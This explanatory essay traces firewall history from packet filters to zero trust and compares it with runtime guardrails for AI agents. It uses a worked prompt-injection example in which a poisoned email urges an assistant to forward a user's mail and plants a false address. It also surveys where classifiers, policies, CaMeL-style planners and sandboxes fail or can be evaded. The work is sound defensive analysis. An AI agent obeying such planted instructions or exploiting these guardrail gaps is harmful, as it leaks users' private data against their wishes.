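In ESJ's *Firewall Market Grows 143 Percent* (1998), IDC's research director Chris Christiansen predicted that firewalls would soon become platforms for other security products, and eventually a feature of something else. The first prediction has held up well. Nir Zuk had helped build Check Point's stateful filter, and by 2008 he was chief technology officer of Palo Alto Networks, which sold firewalls that recognise applications. IDC (2025) put Palo Alto's security appliance revenue at $947 million for the last quarter of 2024, compared with $380 million for Check Point.

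### When the stricter control loses

Brazil sums up the contest as "good security with negative business implications" losing to "pretty good security with limited business impacts". More generally, a control that fits existing work tends to beat a stricter one, and the stricter idea returns later in a less disruptive form. Firewall history supports this best where the strict control makes people wait for a specialist whenever they want something new. DEC and the White House accepted such waits because they feared leaks and intrusions more. Most organisations did not accept them until transparent proxies and selective inspection made the waiting and retraining much less of a burden.

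The agent guardrails most like application gateways are those that interpret each tool's arguments, or that accept only fixed fields from outside, like the system Abdelnabi and colleagues built for agents that negotiate. Such guardrails will lose ground in the same way if new tools appear faster than anyone can write checks for them, and if the people choosing a guardrail notice blocked work sooner than added risk. A later return would depend on damaging attacks getting through the looser controls, and on strict checks becoming easier to write, perhaps because many tools come to share a few formats. The shortage of checks is the least certain of these conditions, because language models can now write much of the code that TIS's engineers had to write by hand for each protocol. Someone still has to decide what each tool should be allowed to do.

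## Why did organisations stop trusting the inside of the network?

Packet filters and application gateways were placed at the network's boundary, so neither could check traffic between machines inside the network. An organisation that relied on them had to assume that everything inside was safe, although the people who built early firewalls already had evidence that it was not.

### A soft, chewy center

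Around the time of the Morris worm, a sweep of 1,300 machines inside AT&T's Bell Labs found over 300 with at least one known security hole. Cheswick (1990) reports this in *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* and admits that AT&T's gateway had left the machines behind it untested, "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". The gateway kept the worm out, but AT&T was also lucky, because it had a second, unguarded link to the internet and the few outside machines that could have carried the worm across went offline before they could.

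Cheswick responded mostly by strengthening the gateway. He replaced it with a pair of machines, so that an intruder who took over the outer one would still face the restrictions of the inner one. AT&T also scanned the machines behind them for holes and pestered administrators to fix them. But Ingham and Forrest explain that securing every user's machine is expensive and never ends, and that many organisations with a firewall consciously decided not to attempt it. This saved money, but it made any single break-in much worse, because the other inside machines were probably just as vulnerable.

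### Laptops, partners and contractors

Trusting the inside of the network depended on its machines staying there. By the late 1990s employees were working from home, and companies were opening parts of their networks to business partners. Many remote workers connected through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that places a distant computer on the company's network as if it were in the office.

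*Designing Firewalls* (Keromytis and Prevelakis, 2007) gives the hypothetical example of a sales manager who takes a laptop to visit clients. If the VPN carries only company traffic, the laptop can pick up a virus from the open internet and bring it into the company network. Sending all traffic through the VPN closes that route, but the virus can still arrive on a USB stick. The paper also mentions an employee who plugs a wireless base station into the office network to work from the lounge. Anyone within radio range may then be able to get in without passing through the firewall.

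*Implementing a Distributed Firewall* (Ioannidis, Keromytis and colleagues, 2000) had already stated that the trust in all insiders "has not been valid for a long time". Cloud services later moved some of the data outside as well, and the network boundary no longer matched where the data was or who should have access to it. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) reports that some of Google's company services no longer ran on its premises by 2011, while contractors working in its offices needed only a few of its resources.

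Organisations first responded by building more boundaries. They put internal firewalls around departments such as legal and finance, and confined VPN users to a buffer network with limited services. This made each trusted area smaller, but somebody had to keep all the firewalls' rules consistent. In 2007, Keromytis and Prevelakis considered this most of the difficulty of using firewalls.

### Bellovin's distributed firewall

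Bellovin's *Distributed Firewalls* had proposed a more thorough solution in November 1999. An administrator writes one policy for the whole organisation, and management software sends it to every machine. Each machine then uses the policy to accept or reject its own traffic.

The machines identify one another by certificates, which are digitally signed files that tie a name to a cryptographic key. A machine proves the name is its own by using the matching secret key. Bellovin planned to do this with IPsec, a standard for encrypting and authenticating internet packets. A machine then counts as "inside" if it holds one of the organisation's certificates. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that a visitor's laptop plugged into the office network is outside, and that an employee's laptop connected directly to the internet has the same protection as an office desktop.

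Bellovin's sample policy lets anyone send mail to the mail gateway, but only the gateway may send mail to the other inside machines. Suppose an intruder controls one employee's desktop and wants to exploit a bug in the mail software on another. Traffic between the two desktops does not pass through a conventional firewall, so the firewall cannot block the attack. Under the distributed policy, the second desktop checks the sender's certificate and drops the connection because the certificate does not belong to the gateway.

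Enforcing rules on the host also solves several of the problems that had led to state tables. The host sent the UDP query or opened the port for the FTP transfer, so it doesn't have to infer from passing packets whether a reply is expected. It can also check who is requesting a file and which file they want, which packet headers don't show.

Bellovin also had a way to penalise unpatched machines. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the administrator sends out a new certificate with the patch and tells every machine to treat only the new certificates as "inside". A machine without the patch loses privileges until someone updates it.

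The design has a weakness, which Ingham and Forrest point out: the firewall is supposed to protect the operating system, but the operating system has to protect the firewall software that runs on it. Bellovin accepted that a user might also switch off the policy to play a game, but replied that an uncooperative insider could get around a conventional firewall just as easily.

That reply works better for stubborn employees than for malicious software. By 2007, according to Keromytis and Prevelakis, viruses were already turning off virus scanners on the machines they took over, and firewalls on those machines were an obvious next target. Still, if an intruder disables the firewall on one machine, the others keep enforcing the policy, whereas behind a perimeter the first captured machine often gives access to the rest. In 2001, Markham and Payne proposed moving enforcement onto a programmable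 network card, so that it would depend less on the operating system.

Ioannidis and colleagues built a working distributed firewall on OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system, within a year. Because few organisations used IPsec, they also let the firewall identify machines by address, a weaker proof of identity. A few years later, Ingham and Forrest's survey listed distributed firewalls among the methods that organisations had not yet widely adopted.

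### A name and an attack

In 2004 a group of corporate security officers formed the Jericho Forum to argue that companies should plan for the disappearance of the perimeter, which they called "de-perimeterisation". One of their published principles was that every device should be able to maintain its security policy on an untrusted network. This was close to Bellovin's idea, but the Forum's members were people who bought security products.

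In September 2010, John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, introduced the name that stuck, "zero trust", in *No More Chewy Centers*. The title recalls Cheswick's remark. According to ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), Kindervag's report begins with the story of Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker who had sold the means to download other people's credit reports. In TechCentral.ie's *Forrester* (2010), Kindervag says that criminals had recruited insiders and found ways through strong perimeters, so security had to be "ubiquitous throughout the network".

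By then Google had supplied a prominent example. Its *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that intruders had stolen intellectual property from the company and targeted at least twenty other large companies, in a campaign that became known as Operation Aurora. *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google*, Literary Hub's extract from Nicole Perlroth's book, says that employees in the Beijing office clicked a link in a chat message to a page that exploited an undisclosed flaw in Microsoft's browser. Google's engineers then watched the intruder move from computer to computer across the internal network in December 2009.

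Google later rebuilt its internal access under the name BeyondCorp. The website *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* presents this as a response to Aurora, but Google's own accounts are less clear about the cause. Tishbi and colleagues never mention the attack. They date the rethink to 2011 and begin with productivity, because staff outside the office found the VPN a nuisance, especially on phones. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) does not name Aurora either, but it does say that Google's experience had shown faith in the internal network to be "misplaced".

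Aurora probably made it easier to get money and executive support for the project, but it does not explain the design. Google could have responded to an intruder on its network by adding more internal firewalls. The design also let employees work from a coffee shop without a VPN, which is a different problem from dealing with an intruder.

### One request through BeyondCorp

BeyondCorp needs an accurate inventory of every device that Google buys and manages, because only those devices can reach Google's internal applications. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory that drew on more than 15 data sources and took in about three million changes a day. Matching records across sources was hard because one source might identify a laptop by its serial number and another by its hard drive, which a technician might have moved to a different laptop.

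Each device in the inventory receives a certificate that identifies it but does not by itself give access to anything. A program called the Trust Inferer uses the inventory to assign the device a trust level, and each application requires a minimum level. A laptop that lacks some minor patches may drop to an intermediate level and lose access to some applications. One with a reported infection may reach only the services that can repair it, and a stolen one can reach nothing.

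Ward and Beyer follow an engineer who opens Google's code-review application on a company laptop:

1. The request goes to an access proxy on the public internet, and the laptop presents its certificate.
2. The proxy does not yet have the user's identity, so it redirects the browser to a sign-on page.
3. The engineer enters a password and a second proof of identity, and the sign-on system issues a short-lived token.
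4. The browser returns to the proxy, which now has evidence of both the device and the user.
5. The Access Control Engine checks that the user belongs to the engineering group and has a sufficient trust level, and that the laptop is a managed device in good standing with a sufficient trust level of its own.
6. If every check succeeds, the proxy passes the request to the application. If any check fails, it refuses.

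The fifth step repeats on every request, so a laptop whose trust level falls during the morning can lose access without anyone ending its session. Osborn and colleagues report that such changes usually reached the proxies in less than a second. The engineer's location makes almost no difference, because even in a Google building the laptop joins a network that connects only to the internet and a few basic services.

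The access proxy descends from the application gateway, but it sits in front of the organisation's own applications. It avoided the old objections to gateways because most of Google's applications already ran over the web, so one proxy could serve them, and the only extra step for users was a familiar sign-on page.

Against Aurora, the device check would probably have missed the first break-in, because the browser flaw was unknown and even a fully patched laptop would have had it. An intruder who controlled the laptop could also have used any application its owner was signed in to. The main gain would have come after the break-in, because the laptop would have had no privileged network to explore. Bellovin's circular weakness also remains in a milder form. The intruder cannot reach the proxy that makes the decision, but some of the data about the laptop's condition comes from software running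 on the laptop.

### The NIST model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned these ideas into a general model in August 2020. Its Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*, sets out seven tenets, which in simplified form are:

1. All data sources and computing services count as resources.
2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever on the network it originates.
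3. It grants access to individual resources one session at a time.
4. A dynamic policy determines access, using the identity of the user, the application and the state of the device, and sometimes behaviour or surroundings.
5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all the devices it owns or admits.
6. It authenticates and authorises strictly before allowing access, and keeps re-evaluating afterwards.
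7. It collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses this to improve its security.

Google's practice is stricter than the third tenet, since BeyondCorp checks each request within a session.

In NIST's model, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point in the request's path carries out the decision. Within the decision point, a policy engine evaluates the request using the policy and the available data, and a policy administrator signals the enforcement point to open or close the session. In BeyondCorp, the Access Control Engine makes the decision and the proxy enforces it.

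The terms are older than zero trust. Ingham and Forrest explain them when discussing COPS, a protocol from 2000 in which a central policy server makes decisions for firewalls and other devices. Bellovin's design also partly separated the two jobs, but it centralised only the writing of the policy. Each host applied the policy itself, whereas a NIST decision point can use information that no single host has.

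Anything behind the enforcement point is still trusted. NIST compares it to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint mingles in the boarding area. The aim is to make the trusted area as small as possible, ideally a single application.

### Twenty years to catch on

In January 2022 the White House budget office required federal agencies to meet zero-trust goals by the end of September 2024. The Defense Department set its own deadline of September 2027 for a basic level of zero trust, so even an organisation with great resources and a direct order expected to need several more years.

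Deadlines are a poor measure of how widely zero trust is used, and surveys are only somewhat better. The research firm Gartner surveyed 303 security leaders in late 2023, and 63% said their organisations had fully or partly implemented a zero-trust strategy. For most of them, the strategy covered half of their systems or less. Respondents also had some reason to overstate their progress, since zero trust had become the recommended practice. Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* acknowledges that many organisations consider it too hard, slow or costly.

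Organisations kept their perimeter firewalls throughout. NIST expected most of them to run both models side by side, and vendors such as Palo Alto were still selling firewalls on a large scale in 2024. There are good technical reasons to keep a perimeter: an administrator can change the policy quickly on a few machines, and a flood of junk traffic must be stopped before it fills the network's links. Bellovin never wanted to abandon firewalls either. He noted that 9 of the 13 security advisories issued in 1998 by CERT, a centre that tracks software flaws, concerned buffer overflows, which encryption and authentication do not prevent.

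Google published its account of a company-wide system about 15 years after Bellovin's proposal. The NIST model came almost 21 years after the proposal, and a survey in which most organisations reported at least partial use came 24 years after it. Measuring the delay this way treats zero trust as the successor to the distributed firewall, which is only roughly true. One part of Bellovin's idea, a firewall on each machine, spread much faster. Microsoft turned on a firewall by default in Windows XP in 2004, but it mostly identified other machines by address, and home users had no central policy to enforce.

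In the early years, organisations kept relying on the perimeter because they lacked the technology for the alternative design. IPsec was rare in 2000, and few organisations had the certificates or inventory that the design needed. The perimeter was also easier to manage, which Keromytis and Prevelakis gave as the main reason organisations still preferred it in 2007.

Google's experience points to a cause that is harder to remove. Google had money, engineers and executive support, yet Tishbi and colleagues say that the basics alone took several years. It first simulated the new restrictions on employees' computers to avoid interrupting anyone's work. It began a trial of real enforcement on a computer only after more than 99.99% of the computer's traffic had complied for 30 days, and the computer had to pass that trial for another 30 days before moving to the new network. Osborn and colleagues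 found that some services Google had supposedly shut down were still running, with no clear purpose.

The last part of Google's move to BeyondCorp was the slowest. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) describes printers, specialised software and emergency chat servers that could not use the web proxy. Google granted exceptions, and after the early success managers lost interest while the number of exempt users grew. During the pandemic, the company moved many of these users onto the VPN that BeyondCorp was supposed to replace, and some were still using it in June 2023. The paper's lesson is "when ambient privilege exists, expect systems and users to become dependent on it."

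This dependence probably caused more of the delay than ignorance or cost did. Phones arrived with few old protocols and communicated almost entirely over the web, and Osborn and colleagues found tiered access easier to introduce on them than on other platforms. A new kind of system can therefore adopt zero trust much faster than office networks did. AI agents may do so too, if their owners don't start by giving them broad access that later work comes to rely on.

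## Which runtime controls do AI agents have, and what does each one inspect?

Designers now put guardrails at almost every point where an agent reads, decides or acts. The differences between these guardrails are easiest to follow on one small task.

Ana works in a warehouse office and has an assistant that can search her mail, fetch web pages and send mail. A supplier called Tom has emailed to ask when the warehouse takes deliveries. Ana gives the assistant a link to a web page listing the delivery hours and asks it to send them to Tom. The assistant should search the inbox for Tom's message to find his address, fetch the page and send one email.

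The search also returns a poisoned email from a stranger. The email contains an instruction to forward the week's mail to an outside address and a false claim that Tom has a new address. If the assistant follows the instruction, it makes an extra tool call that Ana never wanted. If it uses the false address, it makes the right tool calls in the right order but writes to the wrong person. Several guardrails that prevent the assistant from following the instruction don't prevent it from using the false address.

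### Rules on tool calls

The simplest guardrail checks each tool call against written rules before the runtime runs it. In *AgentWall*, a rule can refer to the type of action, the file path, the command or the destination, and can allow the call, deny it or leave the decision to the user. Decisions took an average of 0.2 milliseconds in the author's tests because they involve no language model.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar control. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway outside the agent's code intercepts each tool call, so a security team can change the rules without modifying the agent. In an example from AWS's documentation, an agent asks to refund 450 on an order. The gateway turns this into an authorisation request that lists the user, the refund tool, the tool's arguments and the gateway itself, then checks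 the request against the rules.

Ana's task is hard to handle with a fixed rule because Tom works for another company. The stranger can get the mail if the rule lets the assistant write to anyone, but Tom gets no answer if it permits only addresses at Ana's company. The Google paper *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that any fixed policy for a general-purpose assistant has this problem, since the same tool call can be a proper refund under one request and theft under another.

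One solution is to write new rules for each request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model draft a policy from the user's request and revise it as tool results come in. Ordinary code enforces the policy by refusing any call that no rule allows. The model reads tool results when it revises the policy, so the stranger's email can influence the revision. A solver (a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once) therefore compares each revision with the old policy. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect immediately, while those that add permissions need approval.

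The design guarantees only that permissions never grow without approval. If Ana's policy starts with just the mail search and the linked page, adding permission to write to either Tom or the stranger needs approval, and the approver has to tell the two requests apart. If the policy starts by allowing mail to anyone, a fooled model could narrow it to the stranger's address without approval.

Sapien also has a model write a policy for each request, but the policy covers the whole sequence of calls. It uses an extended form of regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns. For Ana, it might permit one mail search, one fetch of the linked page and one email, whose recipient must match the sender of Tom's message. The model writes the policy before the assistant reads any mail, and ordinary code then tracks which step the run has reached.

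The attempt to forward the week's mail fails because the recipient is wrong. Sending mail to the false address fails too, because the policy uses the sender field of Tom's message, not anything the stranger wrote about him. A stranger who could forge Tom's sender address might still get through, as forged packets got through early filters.

This closely resembles stateful inspection, and for much the same reason. Nobody knows the right recipient when the run begins, just as a firewall could not identify the port for an FTP transfer until it had read the PORT command. Experience with packet filters gave reason to expect pressure for guardrails with memory, and Sapien is one example, though a research paper is weak evidence of what companies will buy.

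The resemblance is weaker when the content matters. Code can match an address exactly, but it can't establish whether an email contains only the delivery hours. Sapien can ask another language model that yes-or-no question, a check that Tiffany and colleagues describe as a best effort. If Ana asks the assistant to do whatever Tom's email requests, Sapien has to leave a gap in the policy and fill it after the assistant has fetched the email, which gives the email's author some influence over the rules.

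### Classifiers and editors

Classifiers scan the poisoned email itself before the agent reads it, which rules on tool calls do not do. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes a set of scanners that Meta released in April 2025 and uses in production. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* explains what each scanner does. PromptGuard 2 is a small model that sorts text into attacks and ordinary content, and a pattern scanner searches for known phrases or secrets. CodeShield looks for security flaws in code that the agent writes. AlignmentCheck has the larger job of auditing the agent's reasoning.

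Meta says PromptGuard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Both are tiny for language models, so PromptGuard 2 can scan every email and web page with little delay. Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall* shows that a scan returns a decision, a reason and a score. The stranger's instruction to forward the mail would probably score high because it resembles known attacks. The false address gives the classifier very little to detect, because a real supplier who changes email providers would send the same sentence.

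Newer systems use classifiers in the same place but do different things with the classification. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier scans files, web pages and other tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a suspicious result still reaches the agent, with a warning to distrust it and return to the user's request. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes classifiers that check both tool inputs and outputs for planted instructions and sensitive data.

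Blocking has a cost in Ana's case, because the search result that contains the stranger's email also contains Tom's. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, therefore have language models edit the traffic. A Minimizer edits what the agent sends to a tool, and a Sanitizer edits what the tool returns. Each tool call goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool *T* with arguments *I*.
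2. The Minimizer reads the arguments, the user's request *U* and the tool's description *D*, and removes information that the request does not require: *I′* = Minimizer(*I*, *U*, *D*).
3. The runtime runs the tool with the edited arguments: *O* = *T*(*I′*).
4. The Sanitizer reads the result, the request and the edited arguments, and removes suspected instructions: *O′* = Sanitizer(*O*, *U*, *I′*).
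5. The agent receives only *O′*, and either proposes another call or finishes.

After the mail search, the Sanitizer should delete the stranger's instruction and leave Tom's message unchanged. If the Sanitizer fails and the assistant tries to forward the week's mail, the Minimizer should remove the messages from the call, since Ana's request does not require them. Neither has anything to compare the false address with, so they probably won't remove it.

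The Minimizer also doesn't see the earlier tool results. If Tom's email asked for a reference number, the Minimizer can't tell that the number belongs in the reply. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that it sometimes removed information needed for the task.

Both components are called firewalls. The closest historical design is the application gateway, because the original text stops at the guardrail. But smap, a mail gateway from 1994, accepted five commands, and persuasive text had no effect on it. The Sanitizer is a language model, so text written to manipulate language models may also work on it.

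### Fixed fields between agents

A guardrail can be much stricter if the other side's messages have a narrow subject, for example if an agent at Tom's company arranges delivery slots with Ana's assistant. Abdelnabi and colleagues designed their firewall for conversations of this type. A language model translates messages into fixed fields, and ordinary code then deletes whatever a specification does not permit. The code can't check names against a list, so it replaces them with labels such as "hotel_3" to prevent anyone from hiding an instruction in a hotel's name.

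An attacker may fool the translating model, but the code lets only permitted fields through. A language model also wrote the specifications, using harmless sample conversations about travel, property and insurance. Each specification has between 112 and 217 fields.

This design blocks an instruction to forward Ana's mail because no field can hold it, but a false price or date still passes if its format and range are right. The design also doesn't suit Ana's inbox, where anyone can write to her about anything. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that a general-purpose assistant cannot restrict language this way, because it has to read ordinary text.

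The other firewall limits what information about the user reaches the assistant. For example, it replaces a home address with "departing from the Paris area" before the assistant receives it. The outside agent's messages never reach this firewall, so they cannot cause it to release more. Network firewalls had no close equivalent, since they could block a file but not make its contents less specific.

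### Judging the whole run

*PASTABench* (2026) points out that many guard models judge each decision separately, which makes it hard to detect a danger that builds up from harmless steps. An agent may have good reasons to read a file of secrets, re-encode a file or make a web request, but doing all three in a row is alarming. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) uses written patterns to look for seven such sequences.

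A language model can look for suspicious sequences of actions that no written rule describes. In *StepGuard* (2026), the guard receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, all earlier actions and results, and the agent's proposed action. In Ana's case, this history would show the stranger's instruction just before the agent's attempt to obey it, which is strong evidence that the instruction prompted the action. But the guard also reads the stranger's text, which could mislead it too.

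Anthropic avoids that in Claude Code. Before a classifier judges an action, the software removes all tool results and the agent's explanations, leaving the user's messages and the tool calls. A classifier of this type can detect that forwarding a week of mail to a stranger doesn't match Ana's request, even without the poisoned email. It does badly with the false address because Ana never stated Tom's address and the classifier has no record of where the agent found it. Anthropic accepts this weakness in exchange for protection against planted text.

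AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed. Anthropic removes the reasoning from its classifier's input because an agent could use it to persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous. Both approaches are reasonable, since an agent under a stranger's influence may reveal this in its reasoning or may produce a convincing excuse.

Checking every action with a large model is slow, so Anthropic skips the check for file reads and edits inside the project. For other actions, the classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block, and reasons at length only if that decision is to block. If the action is refused, the agent can try a safer route, but a person has to step in after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports that Anthropic made this mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans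 from August 14.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, saves more time by reading the whole run once, just before the agent's final reply. Its developers chose that moment because a long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and because most agent frameworks let outside software intervene at that point. This is too late for Ana, because an earlier tool call has already sent her email, and the guard can only withhold the message telling her that the job is done. The developers tested this arrangement only on harms that blocking the final reply could still prevent.

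### A plan made before the mail arrives

A guard that judges an agent's run has to detect when something is wrong. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in March 2025, relies much less on detection because it keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions.

The idea of using two models comes from Willison, who proposed it in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, develops it. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Ana, the plan might look like this:

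```
messages = search_mail("Tom deliveries")
address  = quarantined("Find Tom's address", messages)
page     = fetch_page(link)
hours    = quarantined("Find the delivery hours", page)
send_mail(to=address, body=hours)
```

An interpreter runs the program. Each call to "quarantined" goes to a second model, which has no tools and only extracts a value from the text it receives. The interpreter stores that value without showing it to the privileged model. The stranger's instruction therefore reaches only a model that cannot send mail, and no line of the program forwards the inbox. A plan can contain branches, such as one for weekday deliveries and one for Saturdays. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted text can affect which branch runs but cannot add a new one.

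The false address can still end up in the variable "address". CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and the labels follow the value through the program. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels on the arguments. In a similar email example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the recipient's address keeps its untrusted label because the quarantined model took it from untrusted text.

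The outcome depends on the policy. If send_mail requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops the email to the stranger, but it would also stop an email to the real Tom, because his address comes from the inbox too. A policy based on who may read the data is less strict. It allows the delivery hours to go to the wrong address, because they come from a public page, but it blocks private mail from going there. Tom gets no answer, but no private information leaks.

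The plan alone is enough to rule out new actions. Girrens and Wang (2026) observe in *SPA* that protection against bad values depends on someone writing correct and complete policies for each tool.

CaMeL also needs a request that it can plan in advance. If Ana asks the assistant to do whatever Tom requests in his email, the privileged model can't plan the actions because it isn't allowed to read the email. Abdelnabi and colleagues make the same objection for agents that negotiate, since each reply can change what the agent should do next. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes CaMeL's design by letting a model call tools after reading untrusted text, with labels restricting which calls it can make.

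A further weakness appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. The summary came from a database that contained planted text, and a coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. The messaging agent treated all of its instructions as trusted and also sent the summary to an outside address. The researchers had set no policies on the tools, so they were testing only the fixed plans, but each agent had followed its own plan. The messaging agent trusted the coordinating agent much as office computers once trusted everything behind the firewall. The proposed fix is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

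Girrens and Wang's SPA, from August 2026, deals with what carries over from one request to the next. Its planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. Before any tool runs, software traces two labels through the plan for each value's confidentiality and integrity, meaning how far the system can trust it. The software rejects a plan if a low-integrity value would control an action that requires higher integrity.

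SPA then saves the results with their labels. If Ana asks the assistant to write to Tom again the next day, SPA shows the planner that a saved address exists but not the address itself. The interpreter fetches the address during the run, with its low-integrity label still attached. Saving data from a stranger's email therefore doesn't make it trusted. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because ordinary work depends on outside data.

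SPA's planner gets only one attempt, so it cannot keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the check accepts it. CaMeLoT, which adds a similar check to CaMeL, gives the planner the reason a plan failed and lets it try again. Retrying carries limited risk there because no tool has run yet and the planner has read no email or web page. It would be riskier under SPA's assumptions, in which the planner reads tool descriptions that may be malicious.

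### The machine around the agent

An agent that writes and runs its own code can do a lot in one tool call. Suppose Ana's assistant can also run scripts, and the stranger's email leads it to write one that finds saved passwords and sends them out. An environment control limits which files and destinations the script can reach, regardless of why the assistant runs it. Anthropic uses a different environment control in each of three products.

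On claude.ai, the code runs on Anthropic's servers in an ephemeral container, an isolated environment that lasts for one session. The container uses gVisor, software that handles a program's requests to the operating system so that they don't go straight to the server's kernel. The script would find no passwords, because none of Ana's files are there. Anthropic's main concern with this product was to protect its servers, and to protect its customers from one another. However, the agent can't work on the user's files in place.

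Claude Code has to work on the user's machine, so Anthropic gave it an operating-system sandbox, built with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands in the sandbox can read files, but they can write only inside the project folder and have no network access by default. A malicious script might therefore read the user's passwords but could not send them anywhere. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply these limits to each command, so a persuasive planted instruction or a careless click can cause a command to run outside the sandbox.

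Anthropic also learned that the boundary has to be in place before anything else runs. Claude Code used to load a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a malicious project could run commands before the user answered. It now loads those settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

Claude Cowork, a product for office workers, runs code in a local virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and files. The code can access only the folders on the real computer that the user has chosen, plus a settings folder. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, so the code can't read them. The agent originally ran inside too, but whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. So Anthropic moved the agent out and kept running its code in the virtual machine.

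Anthropic based the level of isolation on what users could judge. A developer can usually read a shell command and decide whether to allow it, but most office workers can't, so Cowork needed a boundary that does not rely on their approval. But the stronger isolation also prevented companies' security software from inspecting what happened inside the virtual machine.

None of the three alone would stop the assistant from forwarding Ana's mail with its normal mail tool. The sandbox controls files, processes and destinations, but the emails to Tom and to the stranger have the same destination, Ana's mail provider. An ordinary network proxy has the same limit. CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, published a design in which all of an agent's requests must go through one proxy and the network drops any other traffic. Its author acknowledges that this controls where the agent communicates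 but does not detect what it intends.

### The firewall counterparts

Each of these controls has a recognisable relative among firewalls and the defences that grew up around them.

| Agent control | What it inspects | Closest network defence | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on tool calls | Tool name, arguments, sometimes the user | Stateless packet filter | A port number identifies a service in the same way for everyone, but the right recipient depends on the task |
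| Rules with a record of the run | The call, plus earlier calls and results | Stateful inspection | Packet headers allow an exact match, but the body of an email does not, and a model writes the rules |
| Text classifiers | Tool results and outgoing text | Virus and mail scanners | Scanners can look for known malicious code, but an instruction can have endless wordings |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | Arguments and results, compared with the request | Application gateway | A gateway follows a fixed grammar, but the text can mislead a model that edits it |
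| Fixed fields between agents | The type and value of each field | Application gateway for one protocol | Mail servers already share a protocol, but here a model has to translate into one |
| Guards that judge the run | The request and some or all of the history | Intrusion detection system | Normal behaviour changes with every request |
| CaMeL and SPA | The plan and the labels on each value | A gateway like smap, which kept outsiders away from a privileged program | Smap's authors chose its commands once, but these systems need a new plan for every request |
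| Containers, sandboxes and virtual machines | Files, processes and destinations | Internal firewall around a department | The agent can still act outside through the user's own accounts |

Networks acquired their defences over three decades, from Mogul's packet filter in 1989 to NIST's zero trust model in 2020. Agents got all of theirs in little more than three years, between Willison's proposal in 2023 and Sapien in October 2026. Some of the isolation tools are older, but companies adapted them for agents in that period.

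The controls did not arrive in order of strictness. CaMeL came out a month before LlamaFirewall's much looser classifiers, and about a year and a half before Sapien combined rules for each request with a record of the run. Products are also combining these controls quickly. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a preview of AgentCore's rules on 2 December. The finished version followed on 3 March 2026, and classifiers were added at the same gateway on 17 June. Within seven months, customers could get both rules, which resemble a packet filter, and classifiers, which resemble a virus scanner, in one product.

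Designers could move this fast because they were adapting existing ideas from firewalls, operating systems and programming languages. Most of the agent controls are now available to companies at the same time.

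## Do content filters for agents fail in the way traffic inspection failed?

Classifiers, the Sanitizer and the guards that evaluate a whole run all read text that another program will act on. Intrusion detection systems did the same with network traffic. In January 1998, two researchers at Secure Networks explained why these systems would miss attacks even if they had a complete list of known attacks. Much of their argument applies to any inspector placed between a sender and a receiver.

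### An inspector in the middle

A typical intrusion detection system copied packets from the network, pieced the conversation together and searched it for signatures, strings of characters that appear in known attacks. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) pointed out that a packet's effect depends on what the receiving machine does with it, which the inspector can only predict. Most machines discard a packet if its checksum, a number that reveals damage in transit, is wrong, but some older ones accepted it. A machine that has run out of memory discards good packets, and nothing in the network traffic shows that it has done so.

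Whenever the inspector and the receiver treat a packet differently, a sender can hide something in the difference. Suppose the inspector searches for the word ATTACK, and the sender puts each letter in its own packet. The search can fail in three ways:

- In an insertion, the inspector accepts a packet that the receiver rejects. The sender adds an X that only the inspector accepts, so the inspector reads ATTXACK and finds no match, while the receiver reads ATTACK.
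- In an evasion, the inspector rejects a packet that the receiver accepts. If the inspector drops the second A, it reads ATTCK, and the receiver again gets the whole word.
- If the sender can crash or overload the inspector, it fails open. It only ever had copies of the packets, so the originals keep flowing and the receiver reads ATTACK with nothing watching.

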